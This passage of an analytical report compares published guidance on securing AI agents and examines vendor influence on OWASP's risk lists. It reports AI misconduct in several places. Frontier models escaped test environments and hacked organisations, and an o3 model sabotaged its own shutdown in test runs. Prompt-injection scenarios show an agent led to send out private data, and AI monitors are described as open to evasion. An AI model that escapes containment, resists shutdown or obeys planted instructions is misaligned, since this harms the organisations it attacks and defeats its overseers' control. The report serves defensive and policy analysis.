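The agencies tell organisations to keep agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They also ask organisations to consider other ways of handling repetitive work, including dropping it, which sellers of agents or agent security have little reason to suggest. For example, an office that wants an agent to compile a weekly report could first check whether anyone reads it.

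The rule about low-risk tasks is hard to apply because the agencies suggest sorting actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility but set no threshold. Read strictly, the rule would forbid the office assistant altogether, because a company's mailboxes and files are full of sensitive material. The document also explains how to handle high-stakes actions by requiring several agents to agree and a person to approve. An organisation that followed the rule would have little use for that advice, so the agencies presumably expect many readers to ignore the rule.

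Those readers face more than 100 recommended practices, including 14 on monitoring and auditing. The agencies don't estimate the cost of any practice or say which ones a small company could skip. Herley's complaint about security advice applies fully here, even though nobody involved is selling anything.

Singapore's Cyber Security Agency opened its addendum on securing agentic AI for public comment in October 2025. Under the addendum, the owner starts by mapping the agent's workflow to find where untrusted input could lead to a sensitive action. For the office assistant, the map would show a path from a supplier's email to the "send" function. The owner might then require approval before anything is sent and leave file search as it is. This method restricts the agent at particular steps instead of ruling out whole tasks.

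The ten incident-response practices that NIST, NSA and CISA published in October 2026 have a narrower purpose. They followed a summer in which, as Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, reports, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations. The agencies call these systems "super intelligence", the government's new preferred term, but wrote mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. The practices fall into five stages:

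- Prepare: build technical controls, and get staff ready to respond.
- Detect: monitor for unexpected activity, and make sure the monitors themselves are secure.
- Respond: preserve and analyse evidence, and shut the activity down.
- Recover: verify containment before the agent starts again.
- Report: coordinate with affected parties, notify the government, and inform the public.

Least privilege is the first control under the first practice. The agencies also want developers to restrict agents to a list of permitted network destinations where possible, and to assume that agents will often find and exploit misconfigurations. They don't tell developers to avoid particular tasks, but Johnson reports that they want policies on when to take a model or test offline, and want executives to understand the risks before they restart one.

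This document offers limited help with prompt injection. Its definition of a control incident excludes anything an attacker instructed, so it wouldn't cover a supplier's email that tricked the office assistant into sending out the price list. It is sensible to separate agents that exceed their instructions from agents that outsiders hijack, but NSA (2026) blurred the distinction in a press release four days later. The release describes control incidents as actions "outside of the user's intent", which would include the hijacked assistant. Agencies, like vendors, want a wide readership, and the release strongly encourages all organisations using such systems to adopt the practices, whereas the document says only that they "may also apply to deployers".

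### A complaint on behalf of victims

Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece on the technology site TechRadar, that the practices leave victims "dangerously exposed". Parnes co-founded Mitiga, which sells services for detecting and investigating attacks on cloud systems. He has an interest in making this argument because companies that find someone else's agent in their network are likely customers for those services.

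One of the ten practices covers coordinating with affected parties, and the agencies tell developers to set up channels for outsiders to report incidents. But the agencies wrote the practices for the organisation whose agent escaped, and because the practices are voluntary, a victim can't make that organisation follow them.

This gap is more serious than it would be after an ordinary break-in, where the intruder wouldn't share any records with the victim. An AI developer may have a detailed record of which systems its agent entered and what it copied, which could save a victim's investigators weeks of work. A legal duty to notify victims and share the record would close much of the gap, and would probably reduce how much investigation victims had to buy.

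Such a duty wouldn't help when the developer hasn't noticed the escape. Johnson writes that many of the AI companies' own researchers think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have happened over the summer. So victims also need to detect intruders themselves, which is closer to Mitiga's business. They can start with ordinary measures such as keeping logs and being ready to revoke passwords. NIST's general guide to incident response, which the ten practices build on, already covers these measures. The charge in the headline is a fair criticism of how little developers owe to victims, but a weaker argument for buying a product made specially for rogue agents.

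### Two independent researchers

Simon Willison, the programmer who named prompt injection in 2022, warned in a June 2025 post against giving one agent all three parts of what he called "the lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside world. An agent with all three can read an instruction planted in the untrusted content, follow it and send private data to an attacker. Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft.

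The office assistant has all three. Its owner could have it write drafts for the employee to send, block its access to the company's files, or let it read mail only from colleagues. Each change is free but makes the assistant less useful. Willison's rule is about theft. It wouldn't have saved Summer Yue's inbox, because an agent can delete mail without help from an outsider.

Willison is also sceptical of guardrails that vendors advertise as catching 95% of attacks, because an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting through, an attacker would have better than even odds of getting through at least once in 14 attempts. Real attempts are not independent, since a filter that stops one attack tends to stop others like it, but an attacker can also learn from each failure.

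Johann Rehberger looks for flaws in agents, reports them to the makers and then publishes them. In August 2025 he released reports almost daily, mostly on coding agents. The makers' responses varied widely. Microsoft and Anthropic patched flaws he found in GitHub Copilot and Claude Code. Cognition acknowledged his reports about Devin, but about four months later he had heard of no fix and published them.

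The virtual machines that Cognition recommended to NIST protect other customers from a misbehaving agent but don't stop the agent from leaking its own user's secrets over a permitted connection. Rehberger's standing advice is to treat model output as untrusted and put controls outside the model. Readers can't tell from his reports how often such flaws cause harm or how many products he tested without finding one, because he has little to write about when a control works.

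### Two think tanks

In the Future of Life Institute's filing, *NIST RFI Response*, Mallah (2026) asks NIST to treat advanced agents as untrusted until someone verifies otherwise. He recommends technical controls under which owners grant each permission explicitly and for a limited time, and agents can't pass their permissions on. Users should be able to stop any agent, revoke its credentials and review its actions from one place. He also wants a person to authorise any action that can't be undone. The office assistant could then file a document by itself but would have to ask before emailing one, since nobody can recall a delivered email.

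Mallah accepts AI systems that supervise other AI systems only as a supplement to fixed controls. A supervisor may be vulnerable to the same evasion as the agent it watches, whereas a fixed rule can't be persuaded because it doesn't reason. AI Now Institute's *Double Agents* (2026) supports this with a practical example, in which the institute's researchers turned agents built by Anthropic and OpenAI against users who had deployed them for defence. Yet according to Johnson, the president of the research group METR told Congress in October that frontier companies rely almost entirely on AI to monitor models under test, because there are too many records for people to read.

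Sellers and non-sellers do disagree here. In Anthropic's experiment, its classifier stopped far more dangerous commands than paid testers did. That doesn't settle the matter, because Mallah would compare the classifier with a fixed rule, such as a mail tool that can't delete anything, rather than with people. Fixed rules also have limits, as Perplexity admitted to NIST. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend a second agent that checks new tasks against policy, as one of several layers.

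Hayum, Egan and Withers (2026) wrote *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents* for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Their guidance is the closest here to the sellers' own. They describe security as the main barrier to getting economic value from agents, and their list of controls begins with training models to resist attacks (though NIST's question also listed model-level controls first). They name no tasks that agents should never do, but they expect organisations to be wary of using agents around untrusted content until models resist attacks much better, unless the owner can contain the damage.

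Hayum and colleagues explain in useful detail one way to contain such an attack. Suppose an employee asks an AI office assistant to confirm a meeting with a supplier. One model plans the steps before it sees any outside text: read the supplier's email, write a confirmation, and send it. Ordinary code then locks in those steps, so nothing in the email can add another. But the assistant still has to take the reply address from the email, and an attacker could supply a false one. A second layer of code therefore records where each piece of information came from and blocks the message unless the address is on an approved list. The method works less well for written summaries, because no simple rule can tell whether a summary has been corrupted. Hayum and colleagues would have a person review the summary.

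The scheme also depends on someone writing the right rules. If security takes manual effort, they write, "most users will not do it", so developers should build safe settings into their products. They likewise argue that an agent that takes 50 actions and asks for approval on three creates an illusion of oversight, and that developers should train agents to stop at the right moments instead of leaving each user to configure this. Microsoft's February warning about over-broad sharing left most of the corresponding work to customers.

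### What sellers say less often

The table lists advice from this group that is rare or absent in the companies' own guides.

| Advice | Who gives it | What it could cost a seller |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consider dropping the task, or doing it without an agent | Australian Signals Directorate and partners | The sale of the agent and of everything that guards it |
| Never combine private data, untrusted content and outward communication | Willison | Some of the agent's most attractive uses |
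| Make safe settings the default | Hayum and colleagues | Development work, and customers who find the product harder to use |
| Let people with no commercial interest identify the risks | Mallah | Control over what the assessment finds |
| Make incident reports mandatory, and clarify who is liable for harm | Mallah | Bad publicity and lawsuits |
| Keep records of agents' behaviour for a minimum period, such as 30 days | Hayum and colleagues | The selling point of storing nothing |

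There are partial exceptions. OpenAI advises users of its browser agent to stay logged out when they can, which keeps much of the private data in Willison's combination out of the agent's reach. Anthropic made a safer setting the default when it switched on auto mode. Anthropic and Microsoft also asked NIST for a broader definition of an incident, but they did not ask for a duty to report incidents.

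Hayum and colleagues want a voluntary guideline for keeping data about agents' behaviour, because investigators can't learn from incidents that left no trace. The records would leave out most of the content. The researchers acknowledge that customers have good reasons, including privacy and the law, for asking AI companies to store nothing. A company that resisted the proposal might therefore be protecting its customers as well as its sales.

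The two groups agree on most technical controls. Both recommend least privilege, isolation, logging, and human approval for actions with serious consequences. Both also want better ways to identify agents. The six agencies ask for a registry of agents, Hayum and colleagues for open identity standards, and Mallah for a reliable way to check who controls an agent. Among the vendors, Okta and Persona also treat identity as important. The groups differ mainly in the order of their recommendations. Mallah calls his identity scheme a longer-term requirement and wants narrower permissions now, whereas Palo Alto Networks tells customers to apply least privilege in the last of four steps.

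The six agencies put privilege first in their chapter on risks, but the main section on limiting privileges comes last in their chapter on practices. The first recommendation in that chapter is about ranking the instructions an agent receives.

### How disinterested they are

Public agencies have different mandates. The cyber defence agencies are held responsible for break-ins. NIST is also supposed to help American industry, and the centre that sent out the 24 questions in January now has "Advancing Innovation" in its name. This may partly explain why the defence agencies tell organisations to keep agents away from sensitive work, while NIST's October practices help developers resume testing safely. The documents' different audiences would also explain it, particularly since CISA and the NSA helped write both.

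Think tanks depend on donors. Hayum and colleagues attach a statement to their filing that their centre keeps sole editorial control and names its donors every year. Past donors include Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Hayum and colleagues cite security services from Google and Microsoft as examples, but argue that an industry-wide approach would be better. Their identity proposal, however, would benefit large cloud companies, because a developer or cloud provider would vouch for which model an agent runs. An agent on its owner's computer might have nobody to vouch for it and could be shut out of trusted networks. They suggest that needing such intermediaries "could be a feature, not a bug". The donations may have had nothing to do with this proposal, since large cloud companies host many of the agents in commercial use and almost any workable scheme would involve them.

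The same filing shows what selection looks like in a think tank. It sets apart twelve recommendations, and ten of them ask NIST's centre to do something, usually research or coordination. People who study policy for a living tend to think that more study and more policy would help. (NIST had also asked them what government should do.)

The Future of Life Institute's largest known gift came from Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, so it doesn't depend on security sales. But it does have a cause, and the evidence Mallah presents favours it. He cites a Palisade Research test in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 runs when it hadn't been told to allow the shutdown. He leaves out that the count fell to 7 in 100 when Palisade added that instruction, which is still worrying but much less dramatic. He also supports his case against AI supervisors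 with work by the institute's own president, and suggests that government might run an incident-response centre with an industry body such as the Agentic AI Foundation, where the institute belongs to a working group. He discloses these connections, but a reader who checked only for products would miss them.

Independent researchers may earn bug bounties from the companies they test, or work as consultants and speakers. They therefore have reasons to stay on good terms with vendors who pay bounties and to make each flaw sound serious, since they benefit from a reputation for finding flaws. Willison discloses that AI companies give him early access to models he writes about. Some security newsletters are harder to classify because they publish market reports in partnership with vendors they cover. Even if a partner doesn't influence any particular sentence, it may affect which kinds of product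 the report presents as necessary.

The word "independent" is also a problem in the ten practices, where the agencies urge developers to work with independent external auditors. Johnson reports criticism that Anthropic and OpenAI already rely too heavily on a small group of little-known research organisations, such as METR and Redwood Research, and should use established security firms. Those firms would have more experience of break-ins, but they may also want to sell the same developers other services. A small non-profit has less to sell, but it may need the developer to give it access to models. Neither arrangement fixes the problem Anderson saw in the Common Criteria, where the company being evaluated chose its evaluator.

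Sellers also help governments write advice, so agreement between the two groups is weaker evidence that the advice is sound. The six agencies refer readers to a CISA playbook on sharing information about AI security incidents. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* explains that the agency tested a draft of the playbook with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. Cisco's *Enhancing AI Security Incident Response Through Collaborative Exercises* lists OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Palo Alto Networks among the participants in one such exercise.

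NIST worked on incident response in a similar way. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), presented at a workshop in May, quotes the government's AI Action Plan, which directs NIST to partner with the AI and cybersecurity industries on standards for responding to incidents. NIST (2026) listed the head of Amazon's incident-response team for cloud customers among the event's speakers. Agencies should talk to the people who run the systems before writing such advice, but if a vendor and an agency both recommend a control after taking part in the same exercise, their recommendations are not fully independent. The agencies' advice to drop a task or leave it to people is less likely to have come from a vendor.

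Sellers then use the finished guidance in their marketing. In *AI Agents*, an August post for the security firm Darktrace, Cunningham (2026) cited advice from the UK's cyber security centre and called approval of an agent only the starting point. She wrote that the next step is understanding how agents behave once they are running, and Darktrace's business is spotting unusual behaviour. Nozomi Networks' *Applying CAISSI Super Intelligence Incident Readiness Guidance to OT* makes similar use of the October practices for industrial equipment. In its summary of the post, the company promises to show how "inventory, anomaly detection and visibility" fit the practices. Nozomi sells all three, and the summary doesn't mention least privilege, the first control on the agencies' list.

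## Who funds, writes and votes on the consensus documents

Vendors cite OWASP's lists of risks much as they cite government advice. The lists are consensus documents, issued in the name of a community, consortium or standards body rather than one company. Readers give such documents extra weight because they assume that people with different interests had to agree on them. That assumption is fairly easy to check for OWASP's GenAI Security Project, which publishes its rules, sponsorship prices and leaders' names.

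The OWASP project began in May 2023 with a Top 10 list of risks for language models. By April 2025 it had over 600 contributing experts in more than 18 countries, according to IT Brew's *OWASP expands its LLM guidance beyond ‘Top 10’* (2025). In December 2025 it released a second Top 10, for agents.

### How a list is made

Anyone can contribute to the OWASP GenAI Security Project without first joining OWASP, according to its *Becoming a Project Contributor* page. Most decisions are made by what its *Project Governance* page calls lazy consensus, in which a member posts a proposal on Slack and it passes if nobody objects within 72 hours. Disputes go to the lead of the working group, then to a core management team, and finally to the board. Everyone may argue before a vote, but only the votes of working-group leads, core team members and board members count.

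The board and the core team elect new board members, and the board appoints members of the core team. Candidates need a record of useful work, which is normal for an open-source project and keeps decisions with the people who do the work, but also favours people whose employers pay them to do it. A security firm has much more reason than a hospital that uses agents to let an engineer spend a day a week on an OWASP list, because the list concerns the firm's market. The rules don't limit how many voters may work for one company or require voters to abstain when their employer has a stake, although some standards bodies require a balance of interests.

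The rules also don't explain how a risk gets onto a list, though the introduction to the first list, in 2023, did. Contributors wrote up 43 threats and cut them to ten in several rounds of voting, then small teams refined each one before a public review. For the agentic list, "entry leads" took charge of individual risks. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, describe a public draft, thousands of comments, and reviews by national cyber security agencies, regulators, vendors and other companies. An 11-person expert review board also commented, though the rules treat such a board as a "sounding board" and give it no veto. For the 2026 edition of the language-model list, the project also compared its experts' ranking with incident records.

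The rules require the project to document major decisions in public, but they don't require a vote tally. Without one, readers can't tell which risk came eleventh, or whether people from monitoring companies voted differently from everyone else.

### Where the leaders work

Steve Wilson, who founded the first list and sits on the project's board, is an executive at Exabeam, which sells software for spotting unusual activity on company networks. Scott Clinton chairs the project. The OWASP GenAI Security Project's biography of him, *Scott Clinton*, mentions several board and advisory roles at technology companies but doesn't name the companies. John Sotiropoulos and Keren Katz led the agentic Top 10. When it came out, Sotiropoulos worked for Kainos, an IT services company, and Katz worked for Tenable, which sells security products.

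The agentic list credits more than 100 contributors. Its core team and review board were best placed to shape it. In the slide deck *Agentic Security*, Sotiropoulos (2026) names nine people on the core team and 11 on the review board. The table groups them by employer around the time of the list's release. The slides give employers for most of the review board. The other employers come from OWASP's announcements and biographies and from a post by Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents.

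| Employer | Core team | Review board | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zenity, whose main business is securing agents | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Larger companies that sell agent-security products among other things (Amazon, Cisco, Microsoft, Tenable) | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Other companies (Aquia, Kainos, Oracle, RockCyber, SAP) | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Public bodies, research institutes and non-profits | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Employer unclear | 3 | 0 | 3 |
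| Total | 9 | 11 | 20 |

On this count, 7 of the 20 people in the leadership (35%) worked for companies that sell agent-security products. The figure rises to 11 (55%) if the three people in the "unclear" row also worked for sellers and Oracle counts as a seller because it hosts agents in its cloud. It falls to 2 (10%) if sellers include only companies that mainly secure agents. No company had more than two people in the leadership.

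Zenity's share has since doubled, to four of the 20. The December announcement from the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2025) described reviewer Chris Hughes as the head of Aquia, and core team member Rock Lambros as the head of RockCyber. Zenity now lists Hughes as a vice president, and the project's *Core Team Member* page lists Lambros as Zenity's director of AI standards and governance. Job changes made after the list was finished can't have biased it, but they matter for the next edition.

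These figures show who was in a position to influence the list, not whether they did. The 20 are leaders and reviewers rather than a sample of the 100 or more contributors, so the share among all contributors could be much higher or lower. A person's employer is also a poor guide to what she will argue. Two of the reviewers, for example, came from the Microsoft team that attacks the company's own AI products to find their faults.

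It can also be hard to tell whether a vendor's product influenced the list or was based on it. Fujitsu, a sponsor, says it uses the project's material to develop its own tools for scanning agents. Sotiropoulos and colleagues write that GoDaddy's naming service, which the company urged on NIST, implements a proposal from their own OWASP group. GoDaddy still gains if NIST adopts the idea, but that origin makes its filing look less like something devised to sell a product.

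The content of the agentic list is some evidence against capture. Sotiropoulos's summary of its mitigations starts with "intent firewalls" and prompt sanitisation, which security companies sell. It then lists narrow tool permissions, sandboxing and approval of individual actions, and its column of things to avoid starts with giving agents broad privileges or open-ended tools. Vendors who controlled the list would have had little reason to include that advice, which any owner can follow for free, although placing it after the firewalls may still have suited them.

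### What sponsors pay for

The OWASP GenAI Security Project launched its sponsorship programme with 11 companies, all of which sell security products or services (*OWASP Reveals Updated 2025 Top 10 Risks for LLMs*, 2024). Under its *Sponsorship Comittment* form, a gold sponsor with more than 1,000 employees pays $35,000 a year, and a silver sponsor that is a young startup pays $7,500.

In return, sponsors get their logo on the website and in every document the project produces, along with joint webinars, event discounts and badges for their own marketing. The OWASP GenAI Security Project's *Become A Sponsor* page states that sponsorship "does not impact project governance". The voting rules give sponsors no seat, which is consistent with this. Sponsorship could still affect which subjects the project studies, because some of the money pays for particular initiatives, such as research on attack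 testing.

In September 2026, OWASP announced F5 and WitnessAI as gold sponsors and Evoke Security and Mondoo as silver sponsors. All four sell security products. At list prices, they would pay a total of $72,500 to $80,000 a year, depending on which of the smaller three qualify for the startup discount. The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) had already welcomed F5 in March, along with seven others.

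These are small sums in this market. Zenity announced that it had raised $125 million, and $35,000 wouldn't pay an engineer's salary for long. A company that wanted to influence a list would do better to pay an employee to help write it, which requires no sponsorship and wouldn't be visible from the names of the sponsors. Kayla Underkoffler, the Zenity employee on the core team, was entry lead for the list's top-ranked risk, the hijacking of an agent's goals.

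Some companies both fund the project and help write its documents. Straiker, which sells guardrails and attack testing for agents, sponsors the project and hosted its opening party at a security conference in March. Its chief architect contributed to the agentic list. His work may well be good, and the project benefits from having him, but it would be hard to separate Straiker's support for the community from its marketing.

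OWASP's projects differ in what they offer sponsors. The OWASP AI Exchange, a sister project of the GenAI project, lists taking part in developing "global AI security guidelines, standards, and regulations" among the benefits of sponsorship. OWASP's *Antitrust Policy for Board of Directors* (2025) forbids directors from steering strategy or contracts towards any particular company. That policy is written for the foundation's board, and the GenAI project has a separate board.

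### Who donated the Agent Control Standard

The September announcement also reports that the Agent Control Standard "has been donated" to the project, but doesn't name the donor. The press release for the standard's launch in May named Lambros and Zenity co-founder Michael Bargury as coordinators and listed Zenity as a press contact. Pillar Security's *Standardizing the Control Plane for AI Agents* describes that company as a founding contributor. The donation probably came from this group, with Zenity in the lead.

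The standard defines points at which an agent must pause while a policy checks its next action. If the office assistant were about to email the price list, the software running it would first pass the message to a policy, which might compare the recipient with an approved list and return "allow", "deny" or "modify".

This is a sensible design, close to the fixed layer of code that Perplexity recommended to NIST. The specification is free, and a company could write the rule about recipients itself. The standard should also make it easier to switch security suppliers, since a policy that works with one agent platform should work with others.

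The standard also suits the companies behind it. Zenity sells policy enforcement that checks an agent's tool calls as they happen, and Pillar is building the standard into its own platform. Both would save work if every agent platform offered the same connection points. According to the press release, "no single company owns, controls or commercially gates the specification", which may be true even though both coordinators work for the same company.

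The project's core team and board vote on new initiatives, and Lambros is on the core team. OWASP didn't say in its announcement whether he took part in the decision to accept the donated standard, though it could have disclosed an abstention in one sentence.

### The directory and the marketing

The *OWASP Gen AI Security Project Charter* includes keeping an up-to-date list of security products among the project's official objectives. The project's *AI Security Landscape* contains 238 commercial entries and 40 open-source ones, so about 86% are commercial. Visitors can sort them by Top 10 risk. According to the page, the directory is neither comprehensive nor an endorsement.

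Companies write their own entries in the OWASP GenAI Security Project's solutions directory. In its *OWASP LLM Top 10 Solutions Landscape Submission* form, the project promises a review for accuracy and rejects any description that mentions a competitor. The project wants this rule to keep the directory unbiased, but it also forbids the comparison a buyer needs when choosing between two filters. Companies can still claim to be better than their rivals if they don't name them. Fiddler AI's entry, for example, offers "the industry's fastest guardrails".

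A directory of products also leaves out free controls, such as removing the office assistant's "send" function. The directory lists 110 entries for testing and 93 for monitoring, but only 45 for scoping and planning, when an owner would decide what the agent should be able to do. An entry can appear under several stages. The difference probably reflects what companies can sell more than any choice by OWASP.

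Companies tend to drop the warning about endorsement. On the OWASP GenAI Security Project's *Industry Recognition* page, an executive at Aqua, which is listed in the directory, praises the directory for highlighting the products "that best address these needs". The security company Mindgard's summary of the directory, *Analyst Report* (2025), presents it as an industry report that maps "key vendors". A buyer could easily conclude that OWASP had compared the products and chosen the best.

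Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* changes the Top 10 in a similar way. It takes the ten risks in order and gives each a short list of precautions, followed by a box headed "How Palo Alto Networks Helps". Many of the precautions are good and free, such as limiting a tool that looks up patient records to read-only access. But the four precautions for goal hijacking all concern the agent's instructions or behaviour, and none would reduce what a hijacked agent can do.

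Zenity's *The OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, which Underkoffler wrote, states that "runtime intent analysis and guardrails are required" against the same risk. Zenity sells both. Her post welcomes the list as formal recognition that agent security is "its own category" and describes what security teams need as "exactly the architecture Zenity built from day one". OWASP's own summary of the mitigations devotes much more space to narrow permissions. A vendor's summary of a Top 10 can go further than its source, just as the conclusions of some sponsored medical studies go further than their results.

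OWASP's December release came with 19 endorsements, mostly from vendors, but only one, from the company HUMAN, names a product. The project also has reasons to welcome the attention. In March it cited the purchase of five former sponsors by larger companies, including Lakera and Prompt Security among those bought, as evidence of its frameworks' role in "shaping the AI security market". Growth in that market isn't evidence that agents are safer, though a volunteer project can reasonably be proud of its reach.

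### Two other arrangements

The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit consortium known for its guidance on cloud computing, works more closely with individual vendors. For many of its surveys, a vendor pays for the project and helps write the questionnaire, while the Alliance's analysts interpret the answers. The reports disclose this arrangement. The vendor influences the report mainly through the choice of questions. A company that sells identity products will want to ask how many agents have their own credentials, so the report will be about identity even if everyone answers honestly. Vendors have no commercial reason to pay for a survey of how many companies removed tools their agents didn't need.

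The Alliance also publishes research notes produced with the help of AI that haven't been through its official review. They may be accurate, and speed is useful in a field that changes every month. But they appear under the same name as documents that volunteers spent months drafting and reviewing, so a reader who sees a citation to "the Cloud Security Alliance" won't know which kind it is. An OWASP Top 10 has had far more scrutiny than such a note, even if some of it came from vendors.

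The Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, oversees technology that agents run on. Its founders include OpenAI and the payments company Block. In December 2025, Anthropic gave it the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect agents to tools and data. As is usual at the Linux Foundation, the members that pay the most have seats on the governing board. The board controls the budget and admits new projects, so paying members have a formal role that OWASP's sponsors lack. They have no direct say over MCP's design, because each project's maintainers make the technical decisions.

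Anthropic argues that industry-led bodies work faster than formal standards processes, and MCP's history supports this. Anthropic released the protocol in November 2024, and its main competitors had adopted it within about a year, sooner than most formal standards reach a final vote. But moving quickly can also leave security gaps. The first version had no standard way for a remote tool to check whether an agent was authorised to use it. The developers added one in March 2025, when people were already building on the protocol. A slower process might have caught the omission, but it might also have produced a safer protocol that nobody used.

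Donating MCP also helped Anthropic. Competitors are more willing to build on a protocol that Anthropic doesn't own, and Anthropic's agents become more useful as more tools support the protocol. Customers benefit too, so Anthropic's interest is no reason to reject the arrangement.

### The case for letting vendors write

Vendor employees have much of the expertise because they see attacks on many customers, whereas most companies see only attacks on themselves. If the agentic list had excluded vendor employees, it would have lost at least seven of its 20 leaders and reviewers, including both people from Microsoft's attack team. Public agencies and universities supplied good reviewers but could hardly have replaced all those from vendors.

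This experience is also selective. A company that monitors agents learns a lot from the hijackings it observes, but much less from a customer who removed the agent's "send" function at the start and never had an incident to investigate. Its staff can therefore be the best people to describe an attack but not the best to rank ways of preventing one.

Defenders of the process also cite its openness, and the records mostly support them. The drafts were public, and the finished lists are free to reuse. Sotiropoulos's slides name 14 organisations that took part in the consultation on the agentic list. By a rough count, five are large buyers of technology (ABN AMRO, Airbus, JPMorgan, Marsh and Rentokil), and only three (Amazon, Microsoft and Tenable) sell agent-security products. The organisers chose which names to put on the slide, but people without products to sell at least had a chance to object.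 Commenting still gives them less influence than voting would, and buyers are harder to find among the voters, though the project's core team includes Bryan Nakayama, who works for the health insurer UnitedHealth Group.

Defenders can also argue that rival firms check one another, as Wallsten and Oh Lam did about the NIST filings. Rivalry helps explain why the Agent Control Standard is an open specification instead of a description of one company's product. But Zenity and Pillar, which compete for the same customers, both support the standard because each would gain if every company were expected to check agents' actions at runtime.

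## What goes wrong compared with what guidance stresses

The experts who vote on OWASP's lists rank risks by how much they worry about them. OWASP (2026) published a new edition of its Top 10 for language-model applications in August, and for the first time it checked the votes against a record of incidents. The two differed most on prompt injection and misinformation, OWASP's term for output that is wrong but credible enough to act on. Voters ranked prompt injection first and misinformation near the bottom. A ranking based on incidents alone would have left prompt injection out of the top ten and put misinformation near the top.

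### How OWASP combined votes and incidents

Steve Wilson, the project's co-founder, told the security firm ReversingLabs that his team collected 7,714 incident records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm caused by AI, then built classifiers to read them. Of those records, 6,639 had enough detail to sort. In the final ranking, votes counted for 75% and incidents for 25%. The project leaders said the list is a consensus product, and that one noisy year of data shouldn't override the judgment of hundreds of practitioners.

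A simple version of this weighting is

combined score = 0.75 × vote score + 0.25 × incident score.

ReversingLabs and *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a post by the application security testing company Invicti, both report the weights but not how OWASP scored each risk. The scores below are invented to show how a risk with few incidents can still rank first.

| Risk | Vote score | Incident score | Combined |
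| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt injection | 95 | 5 | 72.5 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Misinformation | 20 | 90 | 37.5 |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses (flaws in how an application stores and searches text) | 30 | 10 | 25 |

The combined score weights votes three times as heavily as incidents. Prompt injection leads disclosure by 25 points in the votes but trails it by 65 in the incidents. After weighting, that is a lead of 18.75 points and a deficit of 16.25, so prompt injection stays ahead by 2.5. Misinformation overtakes a risk that voters ranked higher but stays far from the top.

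Small changes to the method would alter the order. If votes counted for 70%, prompt injection would score 68 and fall behind disclosure. With equal weights, it would score 50, behind misinformation at 55. If OWASP had instead awarded ten points for first place, nine for second and so on, prompt injection would have scored 7.5, with full points for votes and none for incidents. A risk that came second on both counts would have scored 9. Invicti reports that votes and incidents fully agreed on disclosure, which finished second, so prompt injection probably won the vote by a wide margin.

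Although the incidents carried only a quarter of the weight, they helped move misinformation from ninth place in the previous edition to seventh. They also supported the votes on excessive agency, which rose from sixth to third. The rise of excessive agency is the most useful result for the owner of an office assistant, because both kinds of evidence support it and the main remedy, removing tools and permissions that the task doesn't need, is free.

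However, the list covers models used as components of an application, and OWASP refers readers to its separate agentic list for models that act on their own. The incident figures therefore apply only partly to agents.

Some vendors have misreported the result. *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) from Superblocks, which sells a platform for building business apps, recommends testing for prompt injection and disclosure first because they are "the highest-incidence risks by a wide margin". The incident data showed the opposite for prompt injection. Security firm Mend.io's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* claims that the incidents show "the most expensive failures are the ones with no attacker". But OWASP's classifiers sorted incidents by type, and counting them can't show which type cost the most.

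### Why prompt injection has so few incidents

OWASP attributes the limited number of prompt injection incidents to successful prevention. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes the report as saying that teams fight injection hard, so "fewer clean exploits reach a public database". This could well be true, since AI labs put a lot of work into the problem. But the same reasoning could justify ranking any risk first indefinitely, because many incidents would be taken as evidence that the risk is serious and few as evidence that the defences are working. This explanation also suits companies that sell defences, including Exabeam and Zenity, which employ the two project leads.

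Wilson also told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their techniques faster than models are improving at detecting them. That is hard to reconcile with successful prevention, unless controls outside the model are stopping most attacks. Testing OWASP's explanation would require comparing well-defended applications with poorly defended ones that hold equally valuable data. If prevention explains the low count, successful injections should be much more common in the poorly defended applications.

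A simpler possibility is that few criminals have tried. Anthropic told NIST in March that phishing and ransomware were still more profitable for most attackers than targeting agents. It added that its list of threats came from research and from attacks staged by its testers, not from observed incidents. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) also reports many academic papers on attacks but relatively few documented cases, though the studies it cites on attackers' preferences date from 2023 and 2024. If this is why the count is low, it could rise quickly once agents have access to more valuable data, as Anthropic expects.

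Victims may also fail to notice or report attacks. People can often see that an answer is wrong, but an attacker who plants an instruction in an email tries to hide it. The EU's AI Act requires some companies to keep logs for at least six months, and Pustozerova and colleagues warn that this period may end before anyone recognises an attack that built up slowly. Vulnerability databases also count flaws rather than victims, so a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot may expose thousands of companies but produce only one record.

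The choice of databases alone can change the ranking. In *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) sorted 100 security advisories about AI-related software on GitHub, a code-sharing site, into OWASP's 2025 categories. Supply-chain risks appeared in 44, excessive agency in 20 and prompt injection in 18. Prompt injection therefore ranked third, but it would have fallen outside the top ten in OWASP's larger collection. None of the 100 concerned misinformation, probably because a false answer isn't a flaw in a software package, so nobody would file an advisory about it.

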